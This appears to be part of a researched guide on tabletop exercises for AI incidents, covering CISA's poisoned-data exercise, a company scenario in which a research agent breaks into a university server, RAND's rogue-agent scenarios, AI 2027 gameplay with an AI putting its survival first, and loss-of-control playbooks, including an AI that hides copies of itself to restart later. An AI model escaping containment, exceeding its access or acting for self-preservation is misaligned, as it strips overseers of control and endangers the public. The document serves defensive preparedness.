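| Hostile emails get past the filter | Is this an ordinary error or an attack? | A record of how many hostile emails the filter usually misses |
| The public dataset turns out to contain poison | Which other models learned from it, and who else uses it? | A list of the data behind each model |
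| Employees have installed a malicious chat model | Which machines opened the file, and which passwords could it reach? | A list of model files and rules for downloading them |
| Government agencies join the response | What do they need to know, and who may tell them? | Named contacts and permission to share |

The poisoned filter and the malicious chat model need different repairs. A security team can isolate a computer that has opened a malicious file and replace its passwords, as it would after any other malware. The filter may contain no malicious code, but it has learned to let certain emails through. The company has to retrain it or switch to an earlier version, and decide how to protect its email in the meantime. An exercise with only AI engineers or only security staff would miss half of this response.

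A company can have a playbook for poisoning and still be unprepared for CISA's scenario. CoSAI's sample playbook covers only detection. A program scans the training data, and a person confirms that the suspicious records are likely to be poison. The playbook doesn't cover whether to keep using the filter, a decision that participants in CISA's scenario have to make.

One drawback of fitting 64 days into an afternoon is that players do not get tired, go on holiday or forget what they decided in the first week. But the compression lets a facilitator ask about things that change slowly. For example, if a company keeps its logs for 30 days, on day 64 it can look back only to day 34, and the logs from day 1 are gone unless somebody saved them.

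Some of the government players skipped the first two modules and joined in the third without knowing what had happened. This mimics a real incident, in which an agency learns of a problem only when a company decides to report it. If these players had taken part from the start, they could have filled the gaps in a poor report from memory. Instead, they had to ask, and the companies would learn from their questions what the report had left out. The late warning about the Medicare breach suggests why reporting is worth practicing.

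The exercise lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI took part, as did the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Justice. According to CISA's handbook, a single group works best with 25 to 30 players. In a single four-hour conversation, 50 people would each have had less than five minutes to speak.

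That is enough for participants to meet each other but too little to test anyone's plan thoroughly, and the reported benefits fit this. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans of CISA said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact in each other's organisations. A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks valued the chance to discuss current and future threats. These are impressions from an organiser and a player, and they do not measure how well anyone responded.

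CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook for handling AI security incidents together, and to hold a second exercise. It held that exercise before releasing the playbook, although Washington Technology had reported that the exercise would come afterward. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators used the second exercise to test a draft of the playbook. This order was better because players could still change the text. The finished playbook, a guide to sharing information voluntarily, came out in January 2025.

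### Adapting the design for a company that trains models

In this invented example, the shop's supplier trains its own models and lets agents built on them do research inside the company. The supplier could reuse CISA's poisoned dataset, but it needs to rehearse a wider range of failures. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes the 2024 exercise's definition of an incident, which covers danger to an AI system, to other systems it enables or creates, and to the information stored on any of them. An agent breaking into an unrelated organisation's server might not fit that definition, and by 2026 several agents had done this.

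The supplier keeps the 64-day timeline and writes five new injects.

| Day | Inject | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A saved model's fingerprint does not match the record, and the model now serving customers came from it | Do you keep serving the current model, and what do you do with the suspect file? |
| 9 | A university reports that one of your research agents has opened files on its server | Who stops the agent, and what do you tell the university tonight? |
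| 10 | The security chief wants to stop every copy of the model, and the head of product refuses | Who decides, by when, and what evidence would change the decision? |
| 12 | A regulator telephones and asks whether the agent has entered any other systems | Who answers, and what do you say about what you don't know? |
| 40 | A second search of the logs finds another affected organisation | Whom do you correct, and who admits that the first search was incomplete? |

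On day 3, repairing the suspect model may conflict with investigating it, because an engineer may want to overwrite the file with a good copy. CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containing an incident, and giving investigators the original prompts, settings and replies. Ideally, somebody seals a copy of the suspect file and finds an earlier version with a matching fingerprint. If the players assume that such a version exists, the facilitator can ask who has checked.

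On day 9, copying everything before cutting the agent's network connection could give it more time inside the university's server. The players should notice that they can cut the connection immediately and still preserve the model and its logs. They will probably have to work this out themselves, because CoSAI's six sample playbooks all concern attacks on a company's own systems, and its example of a "rogue" agent is one that closes a curtain when the user says thanks.

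The same inject exposes a weakness in CoSAI's sample roles, in which legal staff decide what to tell outsiders and the AI engineer is only informed. That may work for a press statement, but the university's security staff need to know which account the agent used and which files it opened, and the engineer is the person who can tell them. A good outcome would be a phone call between the two technical teams that evening, with a lawyer listening if necessary.

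For the disputed shutdown on day 10, the planners should give each side true but inconvenient facts. The security chief knows that the monitor has flagged one of 40 agents but checks only a tenth of their actions. The head of product knows that 300 businesses use the model and that one of them runs a clinic's appointment line. In CoSAI's sample roles, the incident commander has the final say over taking a model offline, but the roles include neither a head of product nor a chief executive. The exercise can test whether the commander still has the final say after one of them calls.

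The players also have options between leaving a system running and shutting it down. CoSAI lists disabling an agent's tools, returning to an earlier model, limiting the number of requests and putting a human in the loop. The supplier might stop all research agents at once and leave the clinic's service running under closer watch. Another group could reasonably stop everything. The evaluators should record whether one person made the decision, how long it took, and whether the group said what would change its mind.

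The regulator's call on day 12 tests whether the company can give a useful answer while the facts are incomplete. CoSAI notes that different laws and deadlines can apply to the same incident and advises getting legal counsel, so the players need a lawyer in the room and a list of the authorities they may have to notify. The company might truthfully say that it has confirmed one case, has searched logs from only two of its five data centres, and will call again at nine the next morning. Assuring the regulator that no other system is affected would make the last inject, on day 40, much worse for the company. That inject is plausible, because Anthropic had to add a fourth incident to its first three after a later search.

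The supplier can also have a player join late, as CISA does. The person playing the regulator waits outside until day 12 of the scenario and learns only what the other players tell her. She then writes down what she thinks has happened, and the facilitator compares it with a list of ten facts the players had by then. If she has only four, the players can see which six their explanation left out.

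### Finding design faults before the exercise

If a scenario has one right answer, the players guess what the facilitator wants, agree with each other and learn little about how they would handle a real dispute. Planners can check for this by showing an inject separately to two experienced colleagues who won't be playing. If both give the same answer within a minute, the inject needs a competing concern, such as the clinic that depends on the model. Some injects should still have a firm answer, such as warning the university.

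Planners also tend to include too many injects, because each one seems interesting. Twenty injects in 150 minutes would leave seven and a half minutes for each, so the most senior person could answer but others would hardly have time to disagree. Grance and colleagues warn that too many injects overwhelm the players. If the planners can't connect an inject to the decision they are testing, they should save it for next quarter's exercise.

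A missing decision-maker is harder to fix on the day. If a stand-in keeps saying "I'd have to ask my director", every discussion stops there, so the planners should move the date if the director can't come. But in the shop's Saturday scenario, the deputy may be the right player, since the director would be at home. Having the director in the exercise could hide the fact that the deputy has no authority to act.

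The last common fault is to run an exercise on a plan that nobody has opened. Grance and colleagues advise training the players in their roles first, and suggest sending any advance reading about a week before the exercise. However, people who have just studied the plan can look better prepared than they usually are. The shop can check their usual readiness by asking each player, without warning and before the training, to find the payment company's emergency number in the plan. If only three of the ten succeed, the facilitator records that as the first finding and still has time to show the other seven where the plan is.

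## Rehearsing a national or international AI crisis

If one of the supplier's research agents breaks into a university's server, the supplier can switch the agent off. But if copies of it were running on thousands of computers in 30 countries and interfering with power stations, no company could stop them alone. Ministers would have to decide whether to disconnect data centres, warn the public or ask a rival government for help, probably before anyone could tell them what had happened.

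### The "Day After" method

RAND, which built both Cold War games, has a short exercise format called the Day After for decisions like these. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a version about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. They expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to plan for in detail. The exercise is a way to find out what officials in a crisis will wish they had prepared.

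1. Ten to 16 players take the parts of the president's most senior security advisers, such as the heads of the main departments. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who runs the meeting.
2. In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss options from their imaginary staff and decide what to recommend to the president.
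3. In turn 2, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The players hear a second briefing and make new recommendations.
4. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response.
5. In some runs, the players then work backwards and say what someone should have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

The exercise takes two hours and the players do not have to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. Note-takers record each discussion. Analysts then compare the notes and list the questions the players struggled with, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wanted.

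Two hours leaves little time for detail. If the briefings take 30 minutes, each of 12 players can speak for only seven and a half minutes. The optional last step, working backwards, is worth the extra time because players can ask for tools that nobody has built yet, whereas during the crisis they can use only the tools that the scenario gives them.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In turn 1, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The government does not know who is responsible.

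Turn 2 takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND filled the 50 places as follows.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
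| Current or former senior government decision-makers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts held 33 of the 50 places, and in run 3 most of the imaginary president's advisers were junior analysts. Run 4 was the only one in which every participant had government experience. A finding that appears in all four runs is more convincing than one that appears only in the first three, because it cannot come from the analysts alone.

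### Why the culprit matters so much

In every run, the players' recommendations depended on who they thought had attacked, and the best response to one culprit could rule out the best response to another.

| Suspected culprit | What the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
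| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to co-operate closely against a rogue AI. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in finding out quickly who or what is behind an AI-enabled attack.

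The scenario helped produce this finding. RAND did not tell the players who was responsible until turn 2, and in turn 1 it asked them how to respond to that uncertainty, so any group would have discussed attribution. The conflict between the responses is more informative because it comes from the players' reasoning about China and would have remained if RAND had asked a different question.

The players also looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret responses:

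- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications;
- isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- prepare plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

"No-regret" is too strong a term. Isolating a data centre might be right no matter who attacked, but it could also cut off a hospital that relies on it. The players asked for estimates of the social and economic harm their emergency measures would do.

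Players can choose a response without being certain who the culprit is. If it is either China or a rogue AI, for example, they could give each response a hypothetical score for the damage that would follow under each possibility.

| Response | Damage if China attacked | Damage if a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Work with China to lock down networks | 100 | 20 |
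| Take only no-regret actions | 50 | 50 |

Mobilising gives the lowest average damage only if the players are more than 62.5% sure that China attacked, and working with China does so only if they are more than 62.5% sure that it was a rogue AI. Otherwise they should take the no-regret actions and keep investigating. If better defences reduced the damage in the last row from 50 to 35, the threshold would rise to about 81%, so preparation would give investigators more time. Before the players hear turn 2, a facilitator can ask each of them to write down how sure they would need to be to choose either option. If one says 55% and another 95%, they should settle that disagreement before a real attack.

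A crisis may also have more than one culprit. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a facilitator's briefing for an exercise at the AI Action Summit in Paris, puts opportunistic attackers and a state-sponsored attacker in the same crisis. Players who stop investigating after finding one kind of attacker would miss the other.

### What the players wanted to have ready

Some requests came up in every run of Robot Insurgency, and others in only one or two.

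| What players asked for | Runs |
|---|---|
| A way to shut down chosen machines and infrastructure without shutting down everything | 4 |
| A way to attack the rogue agents | 4 |
| Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
| A private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI | 4 |
| A plan for talking to the public | 2 |
| Communications that the agents could not have compromised | 1 |

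The number of runs in which a request came up is a poor guide to its importance. Every group's plan for turn 2 relied on co-ordinating with companies and foreign governments, but only one group noted that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would need. If RAND had run the scenario only once, it would probably have missed this problem.

Players found the shutdown hard to plan. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could co-ordinate a shutdown. Private companies own most of the equipment, and some of the robots come from abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches, because an attacker who controls a machine's software could disable a software switch. Others worried that giving the government the power to turn off so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

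The two groups that discussed the public could not agree on what citizens should do. Some players wanted a form of civil defence in which citizens might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players' ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. They also asked for rules of engagement, which would settle some of these choices in advance.

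### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

Three European exercises made the attacker's tools known and gave the government a reason not to act. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these Day After exercises, held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the cabinet.

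In turn 1, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The cabinet still has some leverage to press the company to close accounts or strengthen its safeguards.

In turn 2, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so nobody can recall the copies or cut off a user by closing an account. Even if the cabinet had persuaded FlowGPT's developer to do everything it wanted, criminals could now switch to the new model.

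Several questions took up most of the discussion.

| Question | What made it difficult |
|---|---|
| Is this a national crisis? | Cyberattacks are routine, and the officials had no agreed point at which their speed and scale became a crisis |
| Should we act against FlowGPT's developer? | The government would have to admit a failure and damage a company it had treated as a strategic asset |
| How dangerous is the model? | Only the developer had assessed it, and its assessment might be biased |
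| How do we protect vital systems? | Proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on the systems |
| With whom do we share intelligence? | A small group of allies is safer, but a wider group, perhaps including potential adversaries, could respond to more of the threat |

The officials also saw the crisis as an opportunity, because it brought the attention, money and political will for lasting improvements.

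Their priorities follow from these difficulties. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, because without them they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They wanted a review of the exposure of infrastructure and government systems, so they would know what to protect first. They also wanted the government to have its own experts who could evaluate models. They found it more useful to warn the people most at risk with practical information than to make broad announcements or stay silent. International arrangements had to exist beforehand, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow.

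Their last priority was a regular flow of information from developers to the government, with public funding and procurement contracts as leverage. The late warning about the Medicare breach shows why they might want this. But the leverage works only on companies that want government money, so it might make FlowGPT's developer more open and still have no effect on a foreign competitor that has already released its weights. A review of cyberdefences would help in both turns because it does not depend on developers' co-operation.

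Writing a threshold for declaring a crisis is harder than asking for one. A cabinet might agree, for example, to declare a crisis if AI-enabled attacks close three hospital emergency departments within 24 hours. The facilitator can test this threshold by reporting two closures and an unconfirmed third. If the players argue for half an hour about whether the third counts, the threshold needs a rule for incomplete evidence.

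### Games that explore possible futures

RAND writes the events of turn 2 before the players arrive, so nothing the players decide in turn 1 can prevent them. This suits a rehearsal, where every group should face the same problem. In other games, the players' choices determine what happens over several simulated years, and designers use these games to explore how AI might develop.

In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete to develop AI by spending limited resources on open or secret actions, and dice affect whether an action succeeds. In one game, the player representing China spent heavily on secret actions from the first round. Despite two unfavorable dice rolls, this spending gave China a powerful advantage in cyber operations.

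In a 2025 paper in *Futures*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. The facilitators found that races to build AI were destabilising and that international co-operation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These are facilitators' judgements about play under one set of rules. A game that starts with rivals competing to build AI can show players how a race might go wrong, but not how likely a race is.

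The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, runs a game based on its 2025 scenario AI 2027, in which AI improves itself and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run the game more than 30 times, with participants including researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game takes four hours and works with eight to 14 people. It starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human. China has stolen a copy, and both countries are using the AI to speed up their research.

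One player takes the part of the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing this role. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got one that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round. Adler notes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's, so the game may make a hostile AI look easier to beat than it would be.

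Most runs end with someone building superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. How often superintelligence gets built in the game is weak evidence about the real world, because the AI's abilities grow at the pace set by the AI 2027 scenario. The game also does not independently confirm the scenario, since the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

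The outcome can also depend on which government wants to pause AI development. A player in two variants reported that the humans won easily when the US government was determined to get a pause. When China's government had that aim instead, the AIs won easily, partly because China had much less leverage over the other players. Two games cannot establish how a real negotiation would go, but they give planners a reason to consider how a country could obtain a pause if the leading developer's government did not want one.

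A government could use games like these to find crises it has not considered, then turn one of them into a Day After exercise. For instance, players in the AI 2027 game start with a stolen model. In a two-turn exercise, a cabinet could decide what to do on the morning it hears of the theft, and again when the thief's copy begins to attack other countries.

### What a loss-of-control plan has to contain

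The Robot Insurgency players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, but believed the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. The exercise could show the need for a plan, but there was none to test. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players draft playbooks to criticise in future runs.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes the gaps such a playbook would need to fill. Governments and developers had not agreed on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for. Developers' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain an AI, especially if it had gained control of significant resources. The paper recommends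 clear escalation rules, regular training exercises and fast, flexible containment measures.

The definition of the emergency can change the response. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the stricter definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. If an agent has entered a hospital network but its developer can still switch it off, the incident might meet only the first definition. A health ministry using that definition may activate its plan while a developer using the stricter one still treats the incident as an ordinary fault.

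Gruetzemacher divides the cases where people could still regain control into accidents and conflicts with an adversarial system. In an accident, no AI is trying to escape control. For example, trading programs might react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, which are automatic, easily reset measures that stop or separate systems. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they pass a safety limit.

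An adversarial AI deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what people do. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to such an AI with increasingly severe steps. People authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. His framework has three classes of severity.

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restrictions on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it |
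| 1: major restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, limits on computing | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting the links between their infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

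Class 2 could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers there. If each data centre's circuit-breaker trips by mistake once in 10,000 days, a single data centre would have a false alarm about every 27 years, but a group of 500 would have one about every 20 days. That might be acceptable if each alarm stops one data centre for an hour, but not if any one alarm can switch off the country's power.

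Gruetzemacher's framework leaves detection and verification out of its scope, although this is where a government would most need help. As in Robot Insurgency, the right response depends on the cause, so the people in charge need some idea of whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose between a quick reset and a lasting shutdown. One way to reduce this problem is to let the circuit-breaker trip automatically but require a person to check for signs of an adversary before approving the reset.

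The reset matters because containing an AI does not remove it. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on many people's home devices, along with a program that follows the news. When governments appear to be lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI and restarts it. He therefore wants responders to neutralise the threat before they reconnect anything, and to restart systems in a limited safe mode while they check. He also urges governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies now, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the public can survive it.

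A plan that an exercise could test should cover at least these points.

| What the plan should say | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Which signs suggest a loss of control, and who checks them | Give one group a rogue AI and another a software fault with the same early signs |
| What evidence justifies a more severe response | Supply evidence that falls just short |
| Who can order each step, and who replaces them | Make the first person unreachable |
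| How to disconnect each system, and what else will stop working | Ask the operator who would do it, then ask a hospital what happens next |
| How people will communicate if the AI has compromised the networks | Ban telephones and email in turn 2 |
| Which foreign governments to contact, and how | Have the player for China begin by accusing the United States |
| What would show that it is safe to reconnect | Reveal a hidden copy of the AI after the players have reconnected |

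A scenario like Robot Insurgency, which begins with 26 people already dead, leaves too little time for the early signs of a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington in which players had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. At that stage a false alarm is likely, but there are more ways to stop the AI without much disruption. A facilitator could run both scenarios with the same plan and compare how much evidence players demand before they disconnect anything.

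If an operator says during the discussion that her staff can isolate a data centre in ten minutes, the planners should ask the staff to do it in a functional exercise, on a data centre whose customers have agreed to the interruption. The staff should do it without using the data centre's own network, since the AI might control that network in a real crisis.

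## Running an exercise and judging what it shows

The shop has an afternoon to run its double-refund scenario with ten players and five injects. The afternoon could still be wasted if the facilitator helps the players too much or the shop changes nothing afterwards.

### Running the session

The briefing takes about ten minutes. The facilitator tells the players what the exercise is testing, what day and time it is in the story, and who will read the notes. Players may use only the staff, tools and permissions their organization has today, and when they say they would call someone, they have to name the person. The facilitator should also say that the exercise tests the plan rather than the players, because players who think their manager is grading them will hide what they don't know.

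*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) draws its advice from 15 studies. It recommends one main aim for each exercise, and questions that require a particular decision by a particular time. A facilitator might ask "It is 6:15. Do you stop refunds now?" instead of "How would you respond?", which participants can answer without making a decision.

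Once the players have decided and given their reasons, the facilitator moves on. If the players keep repeating the same argument, the evaluator records the disagreement as a finding and the facilitator reads out the next inject. A silent group is harder to judge. Vykopal and colleagues found that software that delivers the injects lets a less experienced person run an exercise, but a facilitator who only follows the software may not notice whether a group is stuck or just quiet.

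Senior players can also silence junior ones. Chambers and colleagues cite advice to seat people of similar rank together, because some fear making mistakes in front of their superiors. But they also cite an exercise where some groups, separated by role, could not answer the questions. The shop can keep everyone at one table and ask all ten players to write down their decisions before anyone speaks. This takes a minute and records what the deputy thought before hearing the head of sales.

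The hardest part of the facilitator's job is to avoid helping the players. Suppose no player thinks to tell the payment company about the double refunds. If the facilitator asks "What about the payment company?", someone will say they would call it, and the evaluator will record a success. It is better to ask "What else would you do in the next half hour?" and wait. If the players still don't mention the company, the evaluator records the omission and the facilitator brings it up at the end. Chambers and colleagues say this restraint suits an exercise that measures what people can do unaided, while a training session or a complicated game may need more guidance.

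The evaluator takes notes against questions set in advance. These notes are invented.

| Question | What the evaluator wrote |
|---|---|
| When did someone who could stop refunds hear about the problem? | The engineer heard at once, but thought she needed approval |
| Who declared an incident? | Nobody, until the third inject |
| Who took over from the absent manager? | Four players named the deputy, three named the head of sales, three did not know |
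| Who opened the plan? | One of the ten |
| Which claims about the system did nobody check? | "We can stop refunds and leave the chat on" |

The unchecked claim goes to the red team.

### From the debrief to a second exercise

The first debrief, sometimes called a "hot" debrief, takes place before anyone leaves the room. Each player writes down when a real response would have failed, and the most junior player reads first. A second, "cold" debrief a few weeks later gives people time to reflect. Vykopal and colleagues report that trainees consistently wanted more time for debriefing than the schedule allowed, and that without a structured discussion they tended to leave without a next step. If the session is running late, the facilitator should cut an inject rather than the debrief.

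The organisers then write the after-action report. Each change it recommends needs one owner, a date, and a test to show whether it worked, as a red team's finding does.

| Finding | Change | Owner and date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players disagreed about who replaces the manager | Name a deputy for every weekend, with written authority to stop refunds | Head of operations, 14 March | An unannounced Saturday call reaches the deputy, who knows what she may do |
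| Nobody has tried stopping refunds alone | Try it on the test copy and build a switch if it fails | Lead engineer, 21 March | Refunds stop and the chat continues |
| Nobody told the payment company | Add its emergency number to the first page of the plan | Payments manager, 7 March | A new employee finds the number within a minute |

An entry such as "Improve communication" would be useless because nobody could tell when it was finished. A senior manager should review the list after each due date and either close the item, move its date or record that the shop accepts the risk.

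The shop then runs a second exercise to see whether the gaps have closed. If it uses the same story, the players may remember the answers. A better test involves the same decision but a new story, in which the agent sends customers each other's addresses, and includes weekend staff who missed the first session. If the new players still disagree about who takes over from the absent manager, the staff haven't learned what the revised document says.

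Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) note in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* that health services keep identifying the same lessons in exercises and in real emergencies, which suggests that the lessons often don't lead to improvement.

### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, local and volunteer agencies spent eight days working through an imaginary hurricane, Pam, striking New Orleans. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate report, the scenario predicted flooding throughout the city, 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after the storm, and failed hospital generators. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans 13 months later. The scenario's estimate of 67,000 deaths was far too high, but the scenario correctly predicted most of the problems that officials would face.

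The planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they reversed the usual order and used the exercise to write the plan. FEMA thought their proposal too expensive, and the planners dropped pre-storm evacuation and five other subjects. FEMA witnesses later said that other studies and plans already covered pre-storm evacuation. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports Senator Susan Collins's complaint that the cuts also led planners to simulate a storm less severe than one that breached the levees.

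The contractor turned the notes into a 120-page draft within two weeks. The planners had expected to finish it in follow-up sessions, but they postponed the one set for September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. When a session on transport met in late July 2005, participants judged the planning for buses and passengers less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The group calculated that it needed 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived.

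Federal, state and local officials all knew this, but none of them arranged the buses. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

The exercise still helped the response to Katrina. Responders used central triage centres, an idea medical planners had refined during the exercise, and rescue crews followed Pam's method of first moving people to the nearest safe high ground. State and local officials told the Senate that ideas from the exercise had reduced the damage. The Senate chapter concludes that Pam improved the response and could have improved it far more if the planners had finished earlier. The full Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that officials had ignored or paid too little attention to many of Pam's warnings, and the House Select Committee found that they had not fully carried out the exercise's lessons.

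We can only estimate how much it would have helped to have 600 buses waiting when Katrina hit. But the exercise had already identified the need, the quantity and the deadline. An after-action report could also have named one responsible official, set a date for signing contracts with drivers, and scheduled a practice call-out before the hurricane season.

### What studies of exercises measure

Katrina shows that organisations can ignore a good exercise. Most studies do not measure whether people respond better after an exercise. Researchers often sort the evidence using the Kirkpatrick model, which distinguishes participants' reactions, what they learned, how they later behaved at work, and the results for the organisation or its patients. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) added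 a category for performance during the exercise itself. *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* (Frégeau, Vinette and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a larger set of studies.

| What the studies measured | Prashanth and colleagues, 13 studies | Frégeau and colleagues, 70 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 10 | 37 |
| Learning | 10 | 25 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 | No separate count |
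| Later behaviour at work | 2 | 7 |
| Results for the organisation or patients | 3 | 1 |

Prashanth and colleagues counted a study once for every kind of evidence it offered, so their column adds up to more than 13. The upper rows include test results as well as self-reports. Eight of the 13 studies tested participants' knowledge, five asked them to rate their confidence, and five asked them to rate their own knowledge, competence or preparedness. In the larger review, 65 of the 70 studies reported positive results, but only two were randomised trials.

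Self-reported confidence is easy to collect, but it usually makes an exercise look good. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed at the end of an exercise that they were better prepared for a health emergency. They may have been right, but no emergency had tested them. Skryabina and others reviewed 86 studies of health exercises in 2017 and found that knowledge and confidence rose afterwards, but they could not tell whether the gains lasted or improved real responses.

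In March 2017 Manchester's health services held a tabletop exercise and, a week later, an exercise in which staff carried out their roles in real time with simulated casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21.

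| | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Average rating of own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Said their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |

Only the difference in training is statistically significant. People who had taken part felt better prepared, but they did not rate their own performance significantly higher. The exercises may have made little difference, or trained staff may have helped their colleagues, as several interviewees said, which would improve both groups' performance and hide the benefit.

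The interviews are more persuasive because in some of them responders linked the exercise to a decision. One had learned to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries and did so on the night. Another said the hospitals used a new plan for distributing casualties only because the second exercise had shown that it worked. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence strong and objective. That is an overstatement, because the evidence consists of people's own accounts, gathered months later from those who chose to reply. The study is already one of the two in Prashanth and colleagues' review that measured later behaviour, so it does not add to that total.

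### Predicting which teams will succeed

Researchers can measure performance inside an exercise much more precisely. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 76 learners in 23 teams over five sessions of about 90 minutes. The teams handled invented cyberattacks through simulated email and other tools. The researchers sorted the emails into six levels of mental work, from acknowledging a message to drafting a public statement, and compared the highest level in each exchange with the level the task required.

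Teams whose emails did not match the task were less likely to complete it. Each step of mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 2, multiplied the odds of success by 0.65. A team with a 70% chance when its emails matched would have about a 60% chance after one step and 50% after two. For the shop, a mismatch might be answering a regulator's request for an assessment with "Thanks, we are looking into it".

However, the mismatch explained little of the difference in results. The researchers also gave the largest mismatch score to exchanges with no emails, even when the task, such as blocking an internet address, did not need one. This scoring may have distorted the estimate.

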